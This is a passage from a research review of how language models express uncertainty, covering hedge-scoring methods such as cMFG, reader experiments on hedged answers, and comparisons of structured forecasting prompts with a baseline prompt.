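Two variations had better results. Training at four thresholds instead of two made OLMo 3 answer fewer questions as the threshold rose and almost eliminated reversals, though the model still didn't score better than always abstaining at the 75 per cent threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B, the original training raised the score at that threshold from −0.054 to 0.088. Qwen also made slightly better choices when trained on its own record than on another model's, which suggests that it learned something about its own knowledge. Each of these results comes from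 a single training run.

The learned behaviour was also fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the trained OLMo 3 went from answering 1 per cent of questions at the 75 per cent threshold to answering more than 93 per cent. Training at four thresholds didn't prevent this. A developer who reports that a model has learned to abstain therefore needs to test it with other instructions that users are likely to add.

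## Studies of hedging in the wording of answers

When a model answers a question despite uncertainty, hedges in its wording can signal that the answer may be wrong. To test whether these hedges are informative, evaluators convert them into numbers and compare the numbers with either the truth of the claims or the model's confidence in them.

### Turning words into numbers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out the method that most later work follows. They split a response into separate claims, since a model may state one fact flatly and hedge the next. A second language model, guided by a few examples, then rates how decisive each claim sounds, which they define as the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the response.

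The study measures the model's internal confidence by sampling 20 more answers to each question and checking how many agree with the claim. An answer counts as agreeing unless it contradicts the claim, so the birth dates "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree, while "1962" contradicts both.

The rating step is the least reliable. Yona and colleagues found that their ratings broadly matched a survey of how people read 18 probability phrases. But when *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scoring set-up to 300 hedged answers, its ratings correlated at only 0.21 with average human ratings. A different prompt and rating model raised the correlation to 0.67.

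Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a larger set of human ratings. Four language models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and five people rated each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. Tao and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 scoring prompt.

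That comparison favours the small model, which had learned from other ratings in the same survey. Tao and colleagues also discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, then kept only answers with at least three ratings left. This reduced 10,000 answers to 1,622 and made readers look more consistent than they are. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean either 30 or 70 per cent.

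An evaluator can reduce the effect of the choice of conversion table by reporting AUROC, which depends only on the order of the numbers. Two tables that both rank "certainly" above "probably" and "probably" above "perhaps" give the same AUROC, even if they assign different percentages to all three words.

### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues score a response by the average gap between how decisive its claims sound and how confident the model is in them:

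faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims.

A score of 1 means that every claim's wording matches the model's confidence. (The word "faithful" has another use in research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is a separate question.)

For the three earlier claims about the Sydney Opera House, suppose the model names the same architect and opening year in all 20 repeated answers, but only 30 per cent of those answers agree with its figure for the roof tiles. Suppose also that readers take a flat statement as certain, "probably" as 70 per cent likely and "perhaps, but I am not sure" as 40 per cent likely.

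| Treatment | Gap: architect | Gap: year | Gap: tiles | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| "Probably" on every claim | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Doubt on the tiles only | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

Blanket hedging does worst here because it understates the model's confidence in two claims and still overstates it in the third. But its rank depends on the mix of claims. If the model were only 30 per cent confident about the year as well, using "probably" throughout would score 0.63 and flat assertion would score 0.53.

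A model's average faithfulness score depends on which questions the evaluator asks. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence, so it would look highly faithful on an easy test. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by the model's confidence, find the average faithfulness in each band, and give the bands equal weight. A model that never hedges has a cMFG of 0.5, however easy the questions are.

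### Why uniform hedging can score above 0.5

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, and their 2026 paper describes it as the score for wording that is independent of the model's confidence. That is true of flat assertion but not of blanket hedging. If every claim has the same decisiveness d, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, and the score is one minus that gap.

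| Wording of every claim | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| An even chance | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Even wording chosen at random from the whole scale would score about 0.67. So a model could raise its cMFG from 0.50 to 0.75 by sounding half sure of everything, without helping readers tell its firm answers from its guesses.

Published scores fall mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. In a 2024 study, five Gemini and GPT models didn't hedge at all when given an ordinary prompt, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA when the prompt asked for hedges on uncertain answers. Adding examples to that prompt lowered the model's score to 0.53. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, and even with the best of five simple prompts for each set, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.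 In 2026, Yona and colleagues also gave 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models.

None of these scores reaches 0.71, the score that writing "probably" on every claim would get. An evaluator therefore also needs to check whether wording becomes more decisive as confidence rises. The 2024 study plotted decisiveness against confidence for some of its best-scoring combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak relationship. Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across their sets of questions and prompts, and found no statistically significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models.

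### Hedges that models add unprompted

Sadi and colleagues studied how models answer when nobody tells them to express doubt, as in ordinary use. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. In May 2026 they put their 142 factual questions, both in full and without the key reference, to five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They instructed the models only to answer accurately and concisely.

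Two of the researchers sorted answers into three levels by their wording. Answers with phrases such as "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, those with "definitely" counted as assertive, and everything in between, including plain statements, counted as qualified.

The models hedged more of their wrong answers (24.7 per cent) than their right ones (11.1 per cent), but the difference was too small for hedging to be of much use in telling the two apart (AUROC 0.56).

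In the same figures, about 17 per cent of all answers contained a hedge. A reader who checked only those answers would find about a quarter of the errors, compared with about 17 per cent from checking the same number at random.

The wording of answers was no better an indicator of guessing. When the key reference was missing and a model answered anyway, the error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 per cent. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3 to 27.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

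In these results, "unhedged" includes the qualified level, which covers mild hedges such as "likely", so some of the 75.3 per cent did express a little doubt. Gemma 4 31B left 61 per cent of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 83 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings and tested no commercial models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

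#### The label audit

The study also shows how easily an evaluator can misread hedged replies. Some replies only asked for the missing information, for example by saying the model wasn't sure which team the user meant. The scoring rules classed these as abstentions, but the raters had marked most of them as wrong answers.

Both raters had misapplied the rule in the same way, so their close agreement hid the mistake. They gave the same verdict on correctness for 92.5 per cent of the 120 factual replies that both scored. Sadi and colleagues used an AI model to help review 468 replies that contained requests for clarification or refusals, and recoded 247 of them as abstentions. All but nine of the recoded replies were to incomplete questions.

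The original labels would have made the models look less accurate. They would probably also have made the models' hedging look more useful, because replies containing "I'm not sure" would have counted as errors the model had flagged. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of labels against the scoring rules, as well as measure whether raters agree.

### Telling models to hedge

A simple instruction to hedge when uncertain can make wording more informative, though the effect varies widely between models. Tao and colleagues compared this instruction with a plain request on SimpleQA and scored the wording against the truth. These are results for six of their models:

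| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The instruction apparently did more than lower Claude Sonnet 4's confidence uniformly, since that would have left its AUROC unchanged. The instruction had little effect on GPT-5.

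Tao and colleagues counted an abstention as an answer with zero confidence when they calculated AUROC, which can produce a high score even when stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Responder B from the scoring examples gives every claim 60 per cent confidence and is right about 60 of 100. Suppose B declines 50 claims at random, leaving 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the abstentions count as incorrect, all 50 rank below every right answer, and B's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.86. To show that hedging improved, an evaluator needs the AUROC of the answered questions alone, along with the coverage.

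#### MetaFaith

MetaFaith is a more elaborate way of asking for hedges. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some instructions told a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Others described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty, with or without examples of hedging phrases. The description with examples worked best.

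Across ten sets of questions, this version raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 over a plain request and by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction to hedge. It largely preserved accuracy. Twelve other prompting strategies, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions, improved on the simple instruction by at most about 0.08 on average.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts on PopQA that kept the hedging phrases but left out the descriptions of metacognition. The comparison indicates which part of the prompt mattered. The ranges cover prompts written by the two models.

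| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging phrases only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging phrases alone produced about half to three-quarters of the improvement. The metacognitive framing separately contributed about 0.03 to 0.07, though Liu and colleagues call it crucial.

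None of the scores in the table exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by sounding half sure of every claim. The models may not have hedged uniformly, but a rise in cMFG can't rule that out. Human annotators preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple instruction 83 per cent of the time. This doesn't rule out uniform hedging either, because people might like a more cautious tone whether or not the model is cautious about the right claims.

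Liu and colleagues also tested Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt meant to improve calibration against the truth by having a model state relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives a confidence. Across four models and four sets of questions, it lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for factual calibration can harm faithful wording. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, because cMFG can't fall below about 0.2 if all ten confidence bands contain answers, so empty bands must have affected at least some of these scores.

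### Whether models use hedges consistently in their own way

All these scores assume that "perhaps" expresses the same level of confidence in a model's answer as in a person's. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 90 per cent confident. That would mislead a new reader, but someone who learned the pattern could correct for it, as viewers could with the Weather Channel's exaggerated chances of rain.

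Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for such private codes on 11 question sets. For each hedge, they averaged a model's confidence across the sentences in which the model used it, again measuring confidence by agreement across repeated answers. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

Within one set of questions, each hedge corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. The model's average confidence when it used a hedge on training questions predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the average to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. A reader who learned what "perhaps" meant in a model's answers about science could therefore misread the word in its answers about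 films.

The hedges also had similar meanings. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of the hedges' average confidences as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its hedges had a mean confidence of 80 per cent, they would typically lie about 6 points from that mean, so the choice between "probably" and "possibly" would carry little information. Larger models used each hedge more consistently across subjects but distinguished less between hedges.

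A reader can learn something from whether many of the models Liu and Cohan tested hedge at all, but much less from which hedge they choose. For most models, the ranking of hedges on one set of questions had a correlation of at least 0.68 with the ranking on another, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

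Liu and Cohan repeated the test on four models with a MetaFaith-style metacognitive prompt, and the hedges became less distinct in all four. The measure of spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. More uniform hedging could produce both this drop and the higher cMFG scores seen under such prompts, so the higher scores may not reflect a finer expression of doubt.

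### Adding and removing hedge words

An evaluator can also edit the hedges in finished answers and see what changes. In *Pinocchio* (September 2026), Hayes, Pal and colleagues did this while testing a separately trained model, also called Pinocchio, that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Its training data included answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

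On 1,953 new answers from the models in its training data, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. Removing every hedge word from the answers raised Pinocchio's AUROC by only 0.0015, and inserting hedges lowered it by 0.0185.

Removing the models' hedges didn't lower the AUROC, which suggests that they carried little information missing from the rest of the text. Pinocchio evidently relied on the difficulty of the question and the content of the answer. The hedges may still have been informative, but if so, Pinocchio could infer the same information without them. A human reader, who can't make the same inference, might still benefit from them.

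Hayes and colleagues take the small changes in AUROC as evidence that surface hedges barely affect Pinocchio's scores. AUROC can't fully establish that, because adding "maybe" to every answer could have lowered every probability by a similar amount without changing the ranking. A fuller test would also report the average change in the probabilities.

A useful check on any system that grades reasoning is to add "it may be that" to every conclusion. If this raises a method's calibration grade, the system is rewarding hedged wording rather than doubt about the right conclusions.

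### Faithful to the model or to the truth

Researchers disagree about what a model's hedges should match. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that hedges should match the model's own uncertainty, mainly because they think this is attainable. They doubt that models can identify their own false claims well enough to match the truth on obscure facts, whereas a model already contains the information needed to match its own uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one.

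Yona and colleagues (2024) add that requiring hedges to match the truth of claims can be self-defeating. If a model can't tell its true claims from its false ones, it can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which makes the hedges useless. The researchers also argue that hedging can be dishonest. If a model had absorbed a conspiracy theory from its training data and was sure of it, writing "I think so, but I'm really not sure" would misrepresent its confidence.

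The same example also supports the opposing view, because a faithful model would state the conspiracy theory without hedging, and readers would be more likely to believe it. Readers want to know whether the claim is true, and the model's consistency matters to them only as evidence of that. Yona and colleagues reply that such errors are "honest mistakes", which developers can reduce only by giving models more knowledge. Faithful wording would still flag the errors a model is unsure about.

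Those who want wording to match the truth can answer that developers have other ways to catch confident errors. Pinocchio ranked answers far better than the models' own stated confidence did, so a system that can't sort true claims from false ones needn't hedge everything equally. But an outside estimator has to learn from many answers already known to be right or wrong, and it may do worse on unfamiliar questions. Its estimate also doesn't report what the answering model "believes", although readers may not mind.

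*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for matching the hedges in an answer to an estimate of how likely it is to be true. The system estimates how confident the answer sounds and rescales that figure using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that readers would take to mean the new figure, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Yeh and colleagues report that this improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on the kinds of question used for the rescaling.

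This is the recalibrated baseline in verbal form, and it has the same limit. If a model states everything without hedging, its rewritten answers will all carry much the same hedge. Yeh and colleagues allow for this by letting the system start from token probabilities or agreement across samples instead of the original wording.

They also use "faithfulness" for a measure of how much the truth would surprise readers, so their faithfulness scores aren't comparable with cMFG scores. Their measure, Faithfulness Divergence, treats readers' interpretations of an answer as a probability distribution. It calculates how far that distribution should move when readers learn whether the answer was right, and multiplies the result by how strongly the readers agreed.

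Unlike the Brier score, this measure can reward excessive doubt. Suppose a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and readers agree closely on what its wording means (a concentration of 25 in the formula). The expected penalty is about 0.48 for wording that conveys 80 per cent, but about 0.39 for wording that conveys 67 per cent. A method could therefore score better on this measure by hedging more than the facts warrant, so an evaluator should also report a proper score.

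In practice, the two aims conflict less than the dispute suggests. Suppose the answers a model repeats every time are right 80 per cent of the time, and those it repeats half the time are right 40 per cent of the time. Faithful wording would present the first group as certain and the second as having an even chance of being right. Wording matched to the truth would be more cautious about both groups but would still express more confidence in the first. The rankings would differ only when something beyond the model's own consistency, such as an outside estimator, shows that some confident answers are less likely to be right than others.

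In one experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to match its hedges to how well ten of its answers agreed, which is a faithfulness target, and then scored the hedges against whether the answers were correct. On a question set it hadn't trained on, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The gain was smaller on new SimpleQA questions, where AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, less than the 0.66 the model had reached before this training when simply told to hedge.

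Evaluators of a method meant to produce calibrated conclusions have to score its wording against whether the conclusions are true. Measuring the model's internal confidence as well can show why the wording fails. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b's ordinary wording had an AUROC of 0.47, while a measure of agreement across its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78. Agreement therefore contained useful information that the wording didn't convey, and a better prompt might get the model to express it. Where agreement is uninformative, making the wording match agreement more closely won't help readers find the errors.

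## Experiments on how people read hedged answers

The scores for wording in the previous section use a table or a rating model in place of a reader. They can show whether hedges fall on the claims that are likely to be wrong, but only experiments with readers can show whether people notice those hedges and whether they then reject more false claims without also rejecting true ones.

### Hedges placed on errors and hedges placed by the model

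*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, called the Helper, sees a target pattern and tells an AI Worker which of 24 similar pieces to place. The Helper can't see the Worker's board, so they can only judge from the Worker's messages whether it chose the right piece.

The researchers recruited 210 UK residents online and showed them recorded moves from the Helper's side. For each move, participants estimated the chance it was correct and rated how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose to accept the move, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36 per cent of the moves were correct, so a good judge would have accepted fewer than half.

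Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves, two of which included hedges. In one hedged version, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In the other, they added the same hedge wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
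| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges placed by model uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding hedges to known errors made them about as good at this as people who could see the board. The share of wrong moves they accepted fell from 78 to 36 per cent, but only half of that fall came from the hedges. The rest came from the descriptions, which let participants compare the chosen piece with the one requested.

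The two hedged versions used the same wording and a similar number of hedges (36 and 42), so the gap between them is good evidence that placement matters. Participants rated the Worker's confidence about the same in both, at 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for the description alone. A rating of how cautious the answers sounded would therefore not have shown the difference.

To measure the model's uncertainty, the researchers asked it separately for a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Across 554 moves, the probability the model gave its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.65. On the moves used in this experiment, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. About 69 per cent of the hedges fell on wrong moves, compared with about 64 per cent expected from random placement. This version therefore came close to testing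 randomly placed hedges, and a model that could better identify its own errors might help readers much more.

### What a misplaced hedge costs

Thirteen of the model's 42 hedges were on correct moves. Participants who saw only the description accepted 87 per cent of those moves, while those who also saw a hedge accepted 49 per cent. Poelitz and colleagues report this drop descriptively and didn't test it separately, and 13 moves are too few for a precise estimate.

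On the 29 wrong moves that the model hedged, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If these figures are taken at face value, the hedges would lead a person judging all 42 moves to reject about five more wrong moves and about five more correct ones.

Participants also accepted more of the wrong moves that the model had not hedged (62 per cent, up from 56). They may have taken the lack of a hedge as reassurance, although the change is small. When the researchers placed the hedges, participants accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong moves (37 per cent, down from 51).

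Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on a model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. Their evidence for harm is only suggestive, because the model's hedges were not significantly worse than no hedges. They have stronger evidence that the model's hedges were worse than well-placed ones.

Participants rated the exchange smoothest with the original messages, at 4.08 out of 5, even though those messages left them unable to spot errors. With hedges on known errors, they rated it 3.29. Reader preferences, such as those collected for MetaFaith, therefore can't replace a test of what readers decide.

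### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

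Confidence based on the models' token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The token probabilities thus contained information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers.

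In another experiment, the explanations expressed one of three levels of confidence, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, typically in nine words. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

Readers were more confident in an answer when its phrasing expressed more confidence, but also when the explanation was longer, even though the answer was the same. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone.

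Structured reasoning methods often add base rates, rival hypotheses and lists of evidence to an answer. The added length could make readers more confident in a wrong conclusion and offset the effect of a hedge. An evaluator can check for this by showing some readers the full answer and others only the conclusion and its stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test explanations as long as many structured analyses, so the size of the effect for those analyses is unknown.

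Explanations don't always affect confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 for those who received an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, 5.70 for those who received an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 for those who received neither. The groups also reported relying on the system to a similar degree. These results don't directly conflict with those of Steyvers and colleagues, who asked about the model's answers rather than participants' own decisions.

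### When better-informed readers can't act

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They reused the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the phrase happened to suit the model's token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer.

In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement shows that readers picked up information from the phrases about whether an answer was right, but the experimenters had supplied that information. The phrases in ordinary answers carry much less of it, as Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges.

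The estimate could be too low, because every participant saw some phrases that matched the model's confidence and some that didn't. Participants may therefore have learned to give the phrases less weight.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were rejecting doubtful answers, which were right only 39 per cent of the time, but the answers they chose instead were right only 33 per cent of the time.

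These participants couldn't check a doubtful claim, whereas the reader in the earlier cost example could pay £1 to do so. Calibrated wording might therefore still help someone who can look up a source or ask an expert. But the result shows that an improvement in readers' confidence doesn't establish that their decisions improved.

### Calibration defined by the reader

A long answer has no single confidence level, because it makes many claims and may bear on many later questions. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines text as calibrated if people who rely on it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

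One of their examples is a paragraph about a classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The model gives a 75 per cent chance that the book is *Treasure Island*, 15 per cent that it is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and 5 per cent that it is *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. A reader who is later asked for the title would answer *Treasure Island* with 75 per cent confidence. The text meets the definition if such forecasts are correct about 75 per cent of the time.

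The definition covers both words and numbers, and it makes calibration depend on the audience. The same paragraph could be calibrated for doctors who read "likely" as 75 per cent and miscalibrated for patients who read it as 55 per cent. But like other tests of calibration alone, the definition doesn't require discrimination.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write such text. For each topic they sampled eight paragraphs and had another model summarise them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the paragraphs. They trained Llama on the summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer after seeing Llama's paragraph.

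Human readers then made forecasts from paragraphs on 1,008 trivia questions:

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct facts only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summaries with confidence statements | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summaries, then reinforcement learning with a simulated reader | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The ECE of 0.404 is the error rate, because the facts-only paragraphs expressed almost no doubt and readers treated nearly every answer as certain. If readers had given every answer a 60 per cent chance of being correct, the ECE would have been close to zero. To rule out uniform confidence in their own model, Band and colleagues also plotted accuracy at each level of confidence. Readers' forecasts covered a wide range, and accuracy rose with confidence. This is better evidence than the ECE that their model's paragraphs helped readers tell strong answers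 from weak ones.

The readers differed from typical users. Band and colleagues screened 117 crowdworkers, kept the 15 who did best on a long test, and later dropped five whose judgements had diverged from those of the language model Claude 2. They told the readers to take the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, so the task was often to find the right number in the text.

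The trained model also wrote biographies, a task not included in its training. With simulated readers, the ECE across individual claims was 0.27 and accuracy was 47 per cent, compared with 0.60 and 40 per cent for the facts-only model. Band and colleagues say that the models trained to state confidence were more accurate because they made less precise claims. Calling someone an influential engineer is less likely to be wrong than naming the team they joined in 1981. An evaluator comparing methods therefore has to check how specific the answers are, as well as how well calibrated they are.

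Yeh and colleagues have since developed the idea by treating perceived confidence as a range of readings instead of a single number. They simulated a human audience by having three small language models each rate an answer three times, then compared the results with human ratings. This makes it easier to estimate how much readers might disagree about a phrase. But simulated readers have to be checked against people, especially since automated graders can be biased against hedged answers. A confidence rating also doesn't measure what a person would do after reading the answer.

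### Choosing words for a known probability

A model can also fail before anyone reads its answer, when it puts a known probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a risk-communication study from July 2026, tested nine models on this without human readers. Each model received 100 probability estimates from an imaginary forecasting system, on subjects ranging from floods to restaurants. It then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. For estimates clustered tightly around 8 per cent, for example, it might choose "very unlikely" and "highly certain".

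The study scored how closely the order of the phrases matched the order of the underlying numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the exact centre and concentration of the estimates didn't help, so their difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

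This resembles blanket hedging, although the prompt gave the models all the information they needed. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, so consistent wording, like consistent percentages, is not good evidence that an answer is informative.

The low scores probably overstate the problem. The study deducted marks for phrases that a model never used, but even the most spread-out estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would hardly have fit any of them. When the researchers measured uncertainty by variance instead of concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

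GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were also close to published expert definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. But the public may not read "very unlikely" as experts define it, and this design can't detect that mismatch.

### Short tasks, paid readers and inserted hedges

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Those in the puzzle study judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game, and those in Steyvers and colleagues' study rated 40 answers from a model they might never use again. Someone who works with the same model for months could learn how often its hedged answers are wrong, or could stop noticing the hedges. Rating every answer probably also makes people pay more attention to hedges than they would in ordinary reading.

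Paid volunteers answering trivia or exam questions usually have little knowledge of their own to compare with the model's answers. A hedge might prompt a doctor reading about a familiar disease to check one detail, but the doctor might also catch some errors without the hedge. Results from these volunteers could therefore overstate or understate how much hedges help experts.

In the puzzle study and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the researchers controlled where doubt appeared, and it usually concerned a single answer. A structured analysis may include separate hedges about its evidence, assumptions and conclusion, and the reader must work out how those doubts combine. None of these experiments gave readers answers to the same questions from both a structured method and a baseline prompt, so they can't show whether such a method would help readers or only make them more cautious.

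## Experiments comparing structured prompts with a baseline prompt

In the main experiments that compared the same models with and without a structured method, most structured prompts made little difference and a few made forecasts worse. Several of these experiments report only accuracy or a single overall score, so we can't always tell better calibration from better discrimination.

### Thirty-seven prompts and one control

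Schoenegger and colleagues gave four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The questions concerned events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They ranged from whether Ukraine would regain Crimea to whether a French airport would be warmer in a week. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format. The other 37 prompts reworded it or added instructions, and every model received every question with all 38 prompts.

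The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. They subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from each forecast's score for the same model and question, so a negative difference favours the new prompt. They also corrected for the number of tests, because even if none of the 37 prompts had an effect, about two would pass an ordinary significance test by chance.

These are the results for eight of the prompts, with the last two columns in percentage points:

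| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% | Standard deviation of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 | 20.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 | 20.7 |
| Step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 | 22.1 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 | 19.6 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | 13.8 | 18.7 |
| Warning against anchoring | +0.001 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
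| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 | 25.0 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 | 22.4 |

Only two of the 37 prompts differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt asked the model to update its probability after each piece of information, and "Propose, evaluate, select" told it to write five candidate answers, weigh them and choose one. Across all prompts, the models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an increase of 0.03 would cancel most of their lead over a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning well about the probabilities.

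A simpler analysis, also registered in advance, was more favorable to structured prompts. Three of them beat the control even after correction: the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt and one that asked for a general principle first. But the analysis treated up to 391 forecasts per prompt as independent when there were only 100 questions. A prompt that happened to suit one question could help all four models, and the analysis would count that luck four times.

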